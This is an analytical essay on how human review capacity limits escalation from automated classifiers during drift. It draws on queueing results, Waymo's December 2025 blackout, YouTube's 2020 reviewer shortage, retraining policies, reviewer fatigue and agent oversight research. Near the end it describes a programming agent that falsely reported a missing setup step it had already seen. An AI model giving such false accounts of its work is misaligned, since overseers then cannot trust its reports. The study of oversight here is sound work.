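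The 43% is probably optimistic for a real system, because both versions were given the true parameters rather than estimating them. The regimes were also easy to tell apart. A hidden quantity that drove the series tended to keep its sign from one round to the next in one regime and to reverse it in the other, so a few rounds could reveal a switch. In the moderation case, where errors rise from 5% to 10%, 25 labels would provide only about half a nat of evidence about which regime is in force.

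These are forecasting tasks without a human queue, so consulting an expert never delays another consultation. The system also receives the true value in every round, whether or not it consults an expert, which is an important reason it can do without exploratory consultations. To get the same information, a moderation platform would have to label all ten posts that arrive each minute, but its reviewers can handle only six.

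## When is human capacity too small for any escalation rule?

Raising the escalation threshold shortens the review queue, but many organisations can raise it only to a certain level, because a regulator, a contract or their own policy limits the harm from automated errors. A person must review every post above the highest threshold allowed, however long the queue is. If the team can't keep up with those posts, a better escalation rule won't help.

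### The safety limit

Wang and Rachev set a safety limit, *ε*, on the expected loss from automated errors. In each regime *θ*, the limit determines the highest threshold the platform may use:

*T*(*θ*) = the largest *τ* for which E[*c*(*S*, *θ*) · 1(*S* < *τ*)] ≤ *ε*.

The factor 1(*S* < *τ*) equals 1 for a task that the platform automates and 0 for one that it escalates. Tasks that score *T*(*θ*) or more must go to reviewers, so the forced workload in regime *θ* is

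*w*(*θ*) = *λ* · P(*S* ≥ *T*(*θ*)),

where *λ* is the arrival rate.

Take a limit of 0.6 per arriving post in the moderation example. Compared with automating everything, reviewers then have to prevent about 89% of the loss when the classifier is stable and 94% when it is drifting. For the assumed distribution of scores,

E[*S*² · 1(*S* < *τ*)] = 7.5*τ*⁴ − 24*τ*⁵ + 30*τ*⁶ − (120/7)*τ*⁷ + 3.75*τ*⁸.

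The thresholds in the table come from multiplying this by 50 for the stable regime, or by 100 for drift, and setting the result equal to 0.6.

| Limit of 0.6 per arriving post | Stable | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold allowed | 0.249 | 0.200 |
| Share of posts that need review | 54% | 66% |
| Forced workload, posts per minute | 5.4 | 6.6 |

The classifier is stable 80% of the time, so the forced workload averages 5.6 posts a minute. The team can handle 6.0.

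The limit rules out the cheapest policies. The best fixed threshold found earlier, 0.27, is too high in both regimes.

It also matters whether a limit applies to the average loss over all tasks or only over automated ones. Wang and Rachev describe theirs as a limit on the error cost of automated items, but their formula averages over all arriving tasks and counts each escalated task as a loss of zero. In the stable regime, a loss of 0.6 per arriving post is the same as 1.3 per automated post. If the platform promised 1.3 per automated post in both regimes, the drift threshold would have to fall to 0.17, and the forced workload in drift would be 7.3 a minute instead of 6.6. The workload would be higher because automating fewer posts lowers the average loss per automated post much more slowly than it lowers the total loss.

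### The capacity boundary

Let *π*(*θ*) be the long-run share of time in regime *θ*, and let *W* be the forced workload averaged over time, Σ *π*(*θ*)*w*(*θ*). Let *C* be the most the team can review per minute. Wang and Rachev prove that if *W* is below *C*, some policy meets the safety limit with a finite average queue. If *W* is above *C*, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow without bound. The capacity boundary is where *W* equals *C*.

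The impossibility half needs only counting. Suppose the platform never breaks the limit, and let *A*(*t*) be the number of forced tasks that arrive in the first *t* minutes. All of them join the queue. Over a long period each regime takes up its usual share of the time, so *A*(*t*)/*t* approaches *W*. Now let *N*(*t*) be the number of tasks that the reviewers would finish if none of them were ever idle. They can't do better than that, and *N*(*t*)/*t* approaches *C*. The queue is therefore at least *A*(*t*) − *N*(*t*), and

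*q*(*t*)/*t* ≥ [*A*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)]/*t* → *W* − *C*.

When *W* exceeds *C*, the queue grows by at least *W* − *C* tasks a minute on average, however sophisticated the policy is and whatever information it uses. To stop the growth, the platform would have to automate at least that many forced tasks a minute, so an occasional small breach of the limit would not be enough.

For example, a limit of 0.3 would require 6.6 reviews a minute in the stable regime and 7.5 in drift, or 6.7 on average. A platform that kept to that limit would add about 1,070 posts to its backlog every day.

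The other half of the result requires only one policy that works, such as always using the highest threshold allowed. Wang and Rachev appeal to standard results on queues, but a method from *Analysis of Markovian Arrivals and Service with Applications to Intermittent Overload*, by Grosof, Hong and Harchol-Balter (2024), shows why the result holds. The method corrects the queue length by adding the expected number of extra arrivals, over the whole future, from starting in the current regime rather than at a random time. In the example, this correction is about 3.8 posts in drift and −1.0 in the stable regime.

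When all five reviewers are busy during drift, the real queue grows by 0.56 posts a minute. Drift ends at a rate of 0.2 a minute, and each time it ends the correction falls by 4.8, which lowers it by an average of 0.95 a minute. The corrected queue therefore shrinks by 0.39 a minute on average. It shrinks at the same rate in the stable regime, and that rate is exactly *C* − *W*. A quantity that changes in small steps and falls on average whenever it is large has a finite long-run mean. The correction is never more than a few posts, so the real queue has a finite mean too.

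The example is close to the boundary. Tightening the limit from 0.6 to about 0.48 would cross it, as would 7% more traffic. With the limit at 0.6, the classifier could be in drift up to 53% of the time before the average workload exceeded capacity.

Wang and Rachev call this result a "Go/No-Go" criterion. If the forced workload exceeds the team's capacity, they advise managers to stop adjusting thresholds and either hire more reviewers or turn work away. That advice is sound, but the criterion is much less reliable for showing that an organisation is safe when its forced workload is within capacity.

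### Stable on average, overloaded in drift

During drift, meeting the limit requires 6.6 reviews a minute, but the team can do only six. *W* is below *C* only because the team catches up later. *M/M/1 queue in two alternating environments and its heavy traffic approximation* (2021) notes that a queue can be stable overall even if it is unstable in one of two alternating regimes.

With the example's switching rates, this hardly matters. A five-minute drift adds about three posts to the queue, while chance variation in arrivals and completions over the same time typically changes it by about eight. If both switching rates were a thousand times lower, the average workload would still be 5.6, so the system would pass the same test. But drift periods would last 5,000 minutes on average, or about three and a half days, and a typical one would add 2,800 posts. One in ten would last more than eight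 days and add at least 6,400.

The table shows the same calculation for drift periods of several lengths, including those of the shortest and longest real incidents listed earlier. The calculation assumes that the queue starts empty, that the cost of automation doubles, and that reviewers work at their normal pace.

| Length of drift | Backlog at the end | Wait for a new post | Time to clear the backlog |
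|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 3 hours | 100 | 17 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 3.5 days | 2,800 | 7.8 hours | 3.1 days |
| 34 days | 27,000 | 3.2 days | 30 days |

The average queue over the whole life of the system rises just as sharply. For a single server that switches between a high arrival rate *a*₁ and a low one *a*₂, Grosof and colleagues give bounds that follow from a formula first derived by Yechiali and Naor. If the system leaves the two rates at *r*₁ and *r*₂, the average arrival rate is *a*, and *ρ* is *a* divided by the service rate, then

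mean queue ≤ *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *D*), where *D* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)² *r*₁*r*₂ / [*a*(*r*₁ + *r*₂)³].

Making both switching rates a thousand times slower multiplies *D* by a thousand, because the rates appear to the second power in its numerator and the third in its denominator. In the example, with the team treated as one fast reviewer, *D* rises from 0.16 to 162. The formula and a matching lower bound give a mean queue of about 16 posts at the original rates and about 1,380 at the slow ones. The average wait rises from three minutes to about four hours. At Wang and Rachev's charge of 0.5 per post per minute, the delay costs 8 a minute in the original system and 690 in the slow one. The latter figure is more than thirty times the total cost of the best fixed threshold.

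Long queues can form even when there is plenty of spare capacity on average. Grosof and colleagues also consider a server with an average load of 50%, which is acceptable by standard advice for computer systems. The server runs at 20% load for five sixths of the time and at 200% for the rest. A steady load of 50% would produce a mean queue of one job. If the overloads last as long as two jobs take on average, the mean is between 2 and 2.5 jobs, and if they last ten times as long, it is between 11 and 11.5.

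A platform with a finite queue can also meet the safety limit while failing to prevent harm. The limit covers only errors on automated posts, so a harmful post that waits eight hours for a reviewer counts as safe. In Lykouris and Weng's model, each type of post has a lifetime after which nobody views it, so a review after that point prevents no harm. They prove that a platform relying only on its classifier, or only on its reviewers, can incur a loss proportional to the longest lifetime. Their rule weighs the harm from each post against the queue, and its loss grows only with the square root of that lifetime.

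The backlog also depends on whether the platform detects the drift. If the controller does not detect it, the threshold stays at 0.249 and reviewers get no extra work. The loss per arriving post then doubles to 1.2, twice the limit, with no sign of a problem in the queue.

### Planning for the drift period

An organisation needs to check each regime as well as the average. If the forced workload in drift is *w* and no post may wait longer than *H* minutes, the team can keep to the limit for about

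*H* × *C* / (*w* − *C*)

minutes of drift, starting from an empty queue. With a maximum wait of one hour, this gives 60 × 6/0.56, or nearly 11 hours. Drift periods shorter than that need no special plan. A platform whose faults usually take days to repair needs one even though it is well inside the capacity boundary.

Wang and Rachev's misprinted capacity of 7.5 posts a minute shows how easily a manager could miss this problem. That capacity would exceed the forced workload in both regimes, so it would appear sufficient.

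The most direct remedy is to add staff. A sixth reviewer would raise capacity to 7.2 posts a minute, enough for either regime. Six permanent reviewers would be busy 78% of the time. An on-call reviewer would be needed only a fifth of the time, but would have to arrive soon enough. If the sixth reviewer joined 12 hours after drift began, about 400 posts would be waiting, and the larger team would take another ten and a half hours to clear them. On-call staff are therefore useful for faults that last days, but they would hardly help with five-minute ones.

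The platform could instead refuse some of the work. Turning away 8.6% of posts at random during drift would reduce the forced workload to 6.0 a minute. If it refused only posts that would otherwise need review, 5.6% would be enough, because each refusal would save a full review. Either way, it would have to refuse slightly more to leave the team any slack. A bank can decline a doubtful payment, although an honest customer may then be unable to pay, but a hospital can't turn away patients because its classifier is making more errors.

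The people responsible for the limit could also agree in advance to loosen it to 1.0 per arriving post, only during drift. This would cut the forced workload in that regime to 5.7 a minute and stop the backlog from building up. It would allow more harm, but they would have chosen to accept it, which they can't do if the threshold rises quietly with the queue.

Pausing the service turns away all the work, when refusing less than a tenth of it might be enough. Pausing makes sense when leaving tasks waiting would cause harm, or when nobody can tell which tasks are safe to accept.

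### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo paused its driverless taxi service for that sort of reason on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion.

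Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

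The delay also affected first responders, who had no part in the cars' decisions. Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge had slowed its answers to the hotline they call, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

In the model's terms, the cars kept escalating tasks while the queue grew, and delay is especially harmful when a car is waiting in an intersection. Arrivals are independent in the model, but here one event increased requests from many cars in the same part of the city. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

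The case is good evidence that demand for human review can surge past what a team can handle, but it doesn't show that the cars were making more mistakes. Waymo's filing doesn't report how many confirmations the cars requested or how often a remote worker overruled a car. It lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and in over 96% of them the car later continued on its own. The cars may have classified nearly every dark signal correctly, but with low confidence.

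Outsiders also cannot calculate how close Waymo normally is to its capacity boundary, because they don't know how often a car needs help. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their cars need help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

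Waymo mostly responded by reducing the forced workload rather than enlarging the team. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. It described the confirmation rule as a precaution from its early deployment and said it was adjusting the rule to its current scale. This amounts to raising the escalation threshold, which is safe only if the extra context makes the cars' decisions reliable. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can act sooner than it did in December.

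Waymo still pauses service. In November 2026, it stopped its San Francisco service during a storm after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### YouTube without its reviewers

Capacity can also fall while the classifier stays the same. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. According to its post *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be innocent. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up.

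The table uses figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) for the first two quarters of 2020. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
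| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Uploaders appealed nearly the same share of removals as before, but they were twice as likely to win. This could have happened even if YouTube's software had not become worse. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has wrongly flagged. With fewer reviewers, many such videos would have been removed. YouTube said it knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

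The rise in removals looks larger than it probably was, because the first quarter's total was unusually low. WARC (2020) puts that total, 6.1 million, about two million below normal. Removals rose 87% from the first quarter, but 27% from the second quarter of 2019, for which Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports 8.99 million.

The appeals don't reveal the true error rate either. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, which is a reasonable lower estimate of the share removed wrongly. If unappealed videos had been removed wrongly as often as appealed ones, the share would have been about 50%. The true share must be far below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but these figures aren't enough to narrow it down much further.

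YouTube also reduced the harm from each error by generally no longer issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review. In the model, this lowers the cost curve, so less review is needed to meet the same safety limit. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, so people could concentrate on the 325,000 disputed removals instead of all 11.4 million. Appeals can correct only wrongful removals, though, because nobody appeals when the software leaves a harmful video up.

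Facebook faced the same shortage but, according to Tubefilter, removed too little content rather than too much. Across Facebook and Instagram, removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%, and removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half. Unless such posts had become much rarer, many more of them stayed up. YouTube's shortage lasted for months, and Tubefilter (2020) reported in September that the company was bringing more reviewers back.

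## What changes when escalation and repair affect reliability?

Wang and Rachev's model assumes that drift begins and ends at random, regardless of what the platform does, and that reviewers are always right. In practice, platforms influence both drift and reviewer accuracy. Engineers decide how to repair a classifier and often need labels to do it, and overworked reviewers make more mistakes. AI agents may also turn one uncorrected error into several, because they carry the results of one step into the next.

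### Retrain, alert or roll back

Retraining, the obvious response to drift, can make things worse if a broken data feed caused the errors, because the new model learns to fit the broken data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called RAR that either carries on or chooses one of three responses.

| Response | When RAR uses it | Cost, relative to retraining |
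|---|---|---|
| Retrain | A drift detector has fired, at least 70% of the labels for the training data have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points | 1 |
| Alert a person and keep the current model | The detector has fired but another condition for retraining fails, or accuracy or data quality looks doubtful | 0.05 |
| Roll back to the previous model | A newly trained model does clearly worse than the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common category, or receives corrupt data | 0.2 |

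Every new model goes through a trial, which software engineers call a canary. The new model decides 20% of tasks until 300 of them have labels, then all tasks until 600 more have labels, with the old model in reserve. RAR can roll back only during this trial. Cloudflare's engineers ended their fault by restoring an old file, but for a fault like that, RAR could usually only raise an alert.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams, eight real and five with added drift or corruption. A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its responses. When the penalty for retraining equaled one error, simpler policies did better. Retraining on a fixed schedule, or whenever the detector fired, had the best or joint best score on every stream.

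RAR clearly beat both of those policies and doing nothing on only four streams, and only when one retraining was counted as equivalent to a fairly large number of errors. Depending on the stream, that number was between 41 and 237 where RAR's advantage began and between 961 and 1,984 where it ended. Below that range RAR's caution did more harm than good, and above it the best choice was never to retrain.

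Rollback performed poorly. On airline data with subtle corruption, RAR rolled back about nine times per run and scored 25,819 points below the policy that retrained whenever the detector fired, a gap equal to about 5% of the stream's 539,383 records. When the researchers removed the trial of new models, and with it all rollbacks, RAR's score rose on 11 of the 13 streams at the lowest retraining costs, because the trial had rejected many models that would have helped. These results come mainly from one type of classifier and a few underlying datasets, and every error counted the same, so rollback could still help where one bad model could do exceptional harm.

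RAR's rules also ignore the cost of retraining. One of its rivals considers it explicitly, and retrains after an alarm only if

(accuracy lost) × (expected number of tasks before the next alarm) ≥ (cost of retraining, in errors).

If accuracy has fallen by 5 points and 10,000 tasks will arrive before the next alarm, retraining could prevent up to 500 errors. This policy beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when retraining was counted as equivalent to one or ten errors. When retraining was counted as equivalent to 100 errors, RAR did better on five streams. In Wang and Rachev's example, a drift period lasts 50 posts and causes about five extra errors even if the platform automates everything, so retraining would almost never be worthwhile.

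Repair by retraining would also take too long. Under the test settings, waiting for labels, retraining and completing the trial took about 6,390 tasks. At ten posts a minute, that is nearly 11 hours, even if every post gets a label. RAR did better on streams where drifts were far enough apart for it to finish, although only seven streams allowed that comparison. Retraining therefore suits changes that last for days or months, while fixing the data feed is better for an outage of a few hours.

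### What a label is worth during drift

If the platform needs human labels to retrain, a review prevents an error on one post and also helps end the drift for all later posts. The escalation rule so far has left out this second benefit.

The smaller of the two scams described earlier shows how large this benefit can be. It makes up 0.2% of posts, all with risk scores below 0.1. Automating one of these posts costs about 1.1 on average, so if the full price of a review is 4, none of them is worth reviewing for its own sake.

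Now suppose the platform can stop the scam by retraining on 20 labelled examples. About one post in 58 in the group is a scam, so reviewers have to check about 1,160 posts to find them. The reviews cost 4,640 and immediately prevent errors that would have cost about 1,270, for a net cost of 3,370. The scam costs 1 a minute, so the reviews break even if it would otherwise have continued for another 56 hours after the repair. The platform would also have to recover the cost of retraining.

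In the notation of the Bellman equation, if one more label has probability *k* of making the repair possible, the platform should escalate roughly whenever

*c*(*s*, drift) + *k* × [*V*(*q*, drift) − *V*(*q*, stable)] ≥ *f* + Δ(*q*, drift).

The new term is the chance that the label ends the drift, multiplied by the future cost of staying in it. The term is largest when drift is expensive, would otherwise last a long time, and needs few labels to repair. It is zero when labels don't help, for example when engineers only need to replace a corrupt file.

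A busy team limits this benefit because the five reviewers can produce at most six labels a minute. Once they have a backlog, escalating more posts doesn't produce labels any faster, but the platform can still choose more useful posts to label. In the scam example, checking half the low-score group would add about 0.6 posts a minute to the queue and provide the 20 examples in about 33 hours.

### When more review means worse review

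Reviewers with more work may also become less accurate. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) measured this in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, using a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or not, using a decision tree. Anyone who followed the tree correctly would identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others.

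A simple model matched the measured rates to within 10 percentage points. It assumes each object takes 12 seconds, so a person finishes ten, and the computer classifies the rest at random. With 12 objects, the model gives a detection rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 12%. With 15, it gives 75% and 20%, both worse than the 81% and 18% of the automated classifier Kaza and colleagues used in a second experiment.

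Under this model, an eleventh referral replaces an automated decision with a coin toss, which would be a mistake even during drift. If the automated classifier's error rates doubled, it would miss 38% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 36% of the others, whereas a coin toss would get 50% of each group wrong.

However, the measured decline is partly due to the experiment's deadline, since unfinished tasks got a random answer. In a review queue without a deadline, they would stay in the queue. The analysis also left out 10 of the 28 participants because they completed less than 55% of their tasks, so it can't show how the slowest people respond to a heavy load.

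Kaza and colleagues also worked out which tasks to refer, and how many. For a task that the automation thinks is hostile with probability *p*, the referral index is

*R*(*p*, *w*) = (expected cost if the automation decides) − (expected cost if a person with *w* tasks decides).

For each possible workload *w*, the system adds up the *w* highest indices, then picks the workload with the largest total. This accounts for the possibility that one more referral makes the person less accurate on all the others.

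In the second experiment, with 14 valid participants, this policy had significantly lower costs than one that referred seven randomly chosen tasks per round. Most of that gain probably came from better choices about which tasks to refer, because in simulations a policy that chose tasks by the same index but kept the workload constant did almost as well.

The same concern applies to content moderation. Suppose that during drift the platform lowers its escalation threshold from 0.28 to 0.25. Reviewers then get 5.3 posts a minute instead of 4.6, or 15% more. Automating the extra posts would have cost about 4.9 a minute, compared with 90 for the posts reviewers already had. If reviewers used to catch every error and the extra work makes them miss more than about 5%, lowering the threshold does more harm than good. Counting the fees for the extra reviews reduces that limit to under 4%.

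Drift doesn't raise this limit. When it doubles the harm from every error, it doubles both the benefit of reviewing extra posts and the harm from mistakes on the rest. A platform should therefore check reviewers' accuracy at the workload it plans to give them during drift, as well as at their normal workload.

### Reviewers who tire and recover

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day even when the workload stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study with 197 radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

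The system defers a case to the expert when the expert's current probability of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. One version estimates that probability with a recurrent neural network, using the expert's recent results and typical pattern over time. The table compares it with a standard system that ignores time.

| Task | Ignoring time | Tracking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, accuracy with three simulated annotators | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
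| Chest X-rays, AUROC in the general cohort | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Hate speech, accuracy with three simulated experts | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

These tests used simulated experts. Those for everyday images followed the accuracy curves of real annotators, but Mou and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the drift in the X-ray test. They also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three image annotators and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

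Most of the gain on everyday images came from knowing when the expert usually does badly. Withholding all recent results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A platform might therefore get much of the benefit from a good record of how the expert's accuracy varies over a shift. Recent results mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

A system that rarely defers may not detect when the expert recovers, because it can measure the expert's accuracy only on deferred cases. This is the selective labels problem in reverse. Detection is even harder if the classifier and the expert drift together, since a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Mou and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only the expert changes.

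In their model, work doesn't itself tire the expert. Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) add that effect in *Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification*. An operator has one of four fatigue levels, and a heavier workload makes the level more likely to rise. With five tasks, a rested operator detects 78.5% of positive cases, while one at the highest fatigue level detects 52.4%.

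Seraj and colleagues simulated ten rounds of 20 tasks. A policy that minimised only the current round's cost pushed the operator to the highest fatigue level in their sample runs. A policy that looked ahead referred fewer tasks and had a lower total cost over longer horizons. The size of this advantage depends on the model's assumption that operators never recover from the highest fatigue level, which favours caution.

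Fatigue changes the earlier conclusion that a team can't save up spare capacity, because an idle minute may leave reviewers fresher when drift begins. It also makes the length of the drift matter more. A team can reasonably work at full speed for an hour, but keeping up that pace through a week-long fault could make its decisions worse than the classifier's.

### Rework

In the moderation example, a review is final, but when people review an AI system's work, they often send rejected tasks back for another attempt. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, study a system in which AI workers produce drafts, an automated judge screens some of them, and a person must approve every finished task. Both the judge and the person can return a draft.

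In their main example, AI workers can produce up to 100 drafts per unit of time, and 30% of these drafts are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of correct drafts and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. Each human reviewer can check ten drafts per unit of time. The table gives the number of finished tasks implied by their equations.

| Human reviewers | No screening | As much screening as possible | Best policy |
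|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 55 | 55, screening every draft |
| 8 | 56 | 64 | 65, screening 65% |
| 10 | 70 | 64 | 70, screening none |

With six reviewers, the judge helps because it removes bad drafts before they take up a person's time. With ten, people can check everything, so the judge affects output only by sending back some correct drafts, which the AI workers redo instead of starting new tasks. With eight, Lin and Zhang recommend leaving some of the judge's capacity idle for the same reason.

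The equations assume fixed error rates, but they also show what drift would do. If the share of wrong drafts rose from 30% to 60%, each finished task would need an average of 2.5 human reviews without screening, up from about 1.4. Eight reviewers would be just as busy but finish 32 tasks instead of 56. Correcting a bad draft would then use less human time than sending it back if the correction took less time than 2.5 reviews.

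Lin and Zhang also consider the case where a person's explanation of what was wrong improves the rework. It can then make sense to let some new drafts skip the judge so that people can comment on them, but this is rarely the best use of a full judge. With the error rates above and second attempts that fail half as often, it would be worthwhile only if more than about 81% of first drafts were wrong. In this model, comments improve only the next attempt at the same task, whereas a label used for retraining can improve decisions on every later task.

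### Errors that cause errors

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents whose mistakes may lead to more mistakes. In an example from a programming agent's log, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, and later reported that a setup step was missing even though it had seen the code for that step. The first mistake is an action incident, and the second is a state incident, meaning a false account of the project. The log doesn't show that one caused the other, but a false statement left in an agent's working notes could easily mislead the agent later.

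They describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. The expected rate of incidents of type *i* at time *t* is

*λᵢ*(*t*) = *μᵢ*(*e*) + Σ *φᵢⱼ*(*t* − *u*, *e*).

Here *μᵢ* is the background rate and *e* is the current amount of human checking. The sum runs over all earlier incidents, each with time *u* and type *j*. The function *φᵢⱼ* gives the extra risk of type *i* that remains from an incident of type *j*, and it fades with time. In the simulations, checking multiplies this extra risk by 1 − *e*, so full checking removes all knock-on incidents but leaves the background rate unchanged.

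In a simple version with one type of incident, suppose each incident directly causes *n* more on average, with *n* below 1. Those cause others in turn, so the expected total, including the first, is

1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*).

If *n* is 0.5, preventing one background incident prevents two incidents altogether. If checking halves *n* to 0.25, the total falls to about 1.3.

In Wang and Rachev's model, correcting an error saves only the cost of that error. The controller may take the error as evidence of drift, but correcting it doesn't change the rate at which the classifier switches regimes. In the Hawkes model, correcting an error can also lower the future error rate, so checking has an additional benefit, as a label does when it speeds up a repair. A run of errors in the Hawkes model also fades if no new incidents occur, without a separate regime switch.

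Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones. The first test used 78 held-out sessions, containing 52 incidents, from AgentLogs, a collection of programming agents' records. The second used 950 runs from ODCV-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. The runs contained 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures. In each test, they fitted the same model with and without incident history.

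| Prediction | Gain from incident history, in nats | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of incidents | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

History helps only modestly, because the AgentLogs timing gain is about 0.19 nats per incident, a little over a quarter of the evidence needed to double the odds.

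The researchers call the analyses exploratory. They selected the AgentLogs sessions, the incident labels are provisional, and an incident may have occurred before anyone could have detected it. They also chose the larger test set after trying earlier versions of the model. The intervals don't account for uncertainty from the labels or from trying those earlier versions. ODCV-Bench has no times for individual steps, so that test predicts failures from one decision to the next instead of in continuous time.

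The tests also can't distinguish a Hawkes process from a hidden drift regime, which is a more basic problem. Both make errors cluster, so a recent error helps predict the next under either one. The comparison model ignored incident history, and a regime-switching model might have predicted the incidents just as well.

Experiments that deliberately introduce errors are better evidence of cause and effect. Yan and colleagues cite one where planting mistakes in a language model's context made its later answers less accurate. The effect did not appear in the tested versions that reasoned before answering, so it may be weaker in current agents.

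Their results on when people should take control come entirely from a synthetic environment. The controller learned by trial and error how much to check and how quickly to switch between human and AI control. The score combined the project's quality with penalties for work, risk and handovers.

| Policy | Score starting under AI control | Score starting under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, with incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
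| Adaptive, without the history filters | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI control throughout | −98.1 | not applicable |
| Human control throughout | not applicable | −96.0 |

The history filters tracked how recently incidents had occurred. They helped this learning method, but not two others that the researchers tried. The best policy also depended heavily on quantities that nobody has measured in a real project. In runs that began under AI control, people were in control 0.9% of the time when incidents were half as likely to cause others as in the main simulation, and 73.6% of the time when they were 1.5 times as likely.

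These results concern agents working on one continuing project, so they don't apply directly to a classifier that decides each post separately. A wrong decision on one post normally doesn't affect the input for the next. It could if a successful scam encouraged its author to send more, or if the platform retrained the classifier on its own unreviewed decisions. In the second case, a missed scam would enter the training data as a legitimate post, and the attempted repair would make the same mistake more likely.
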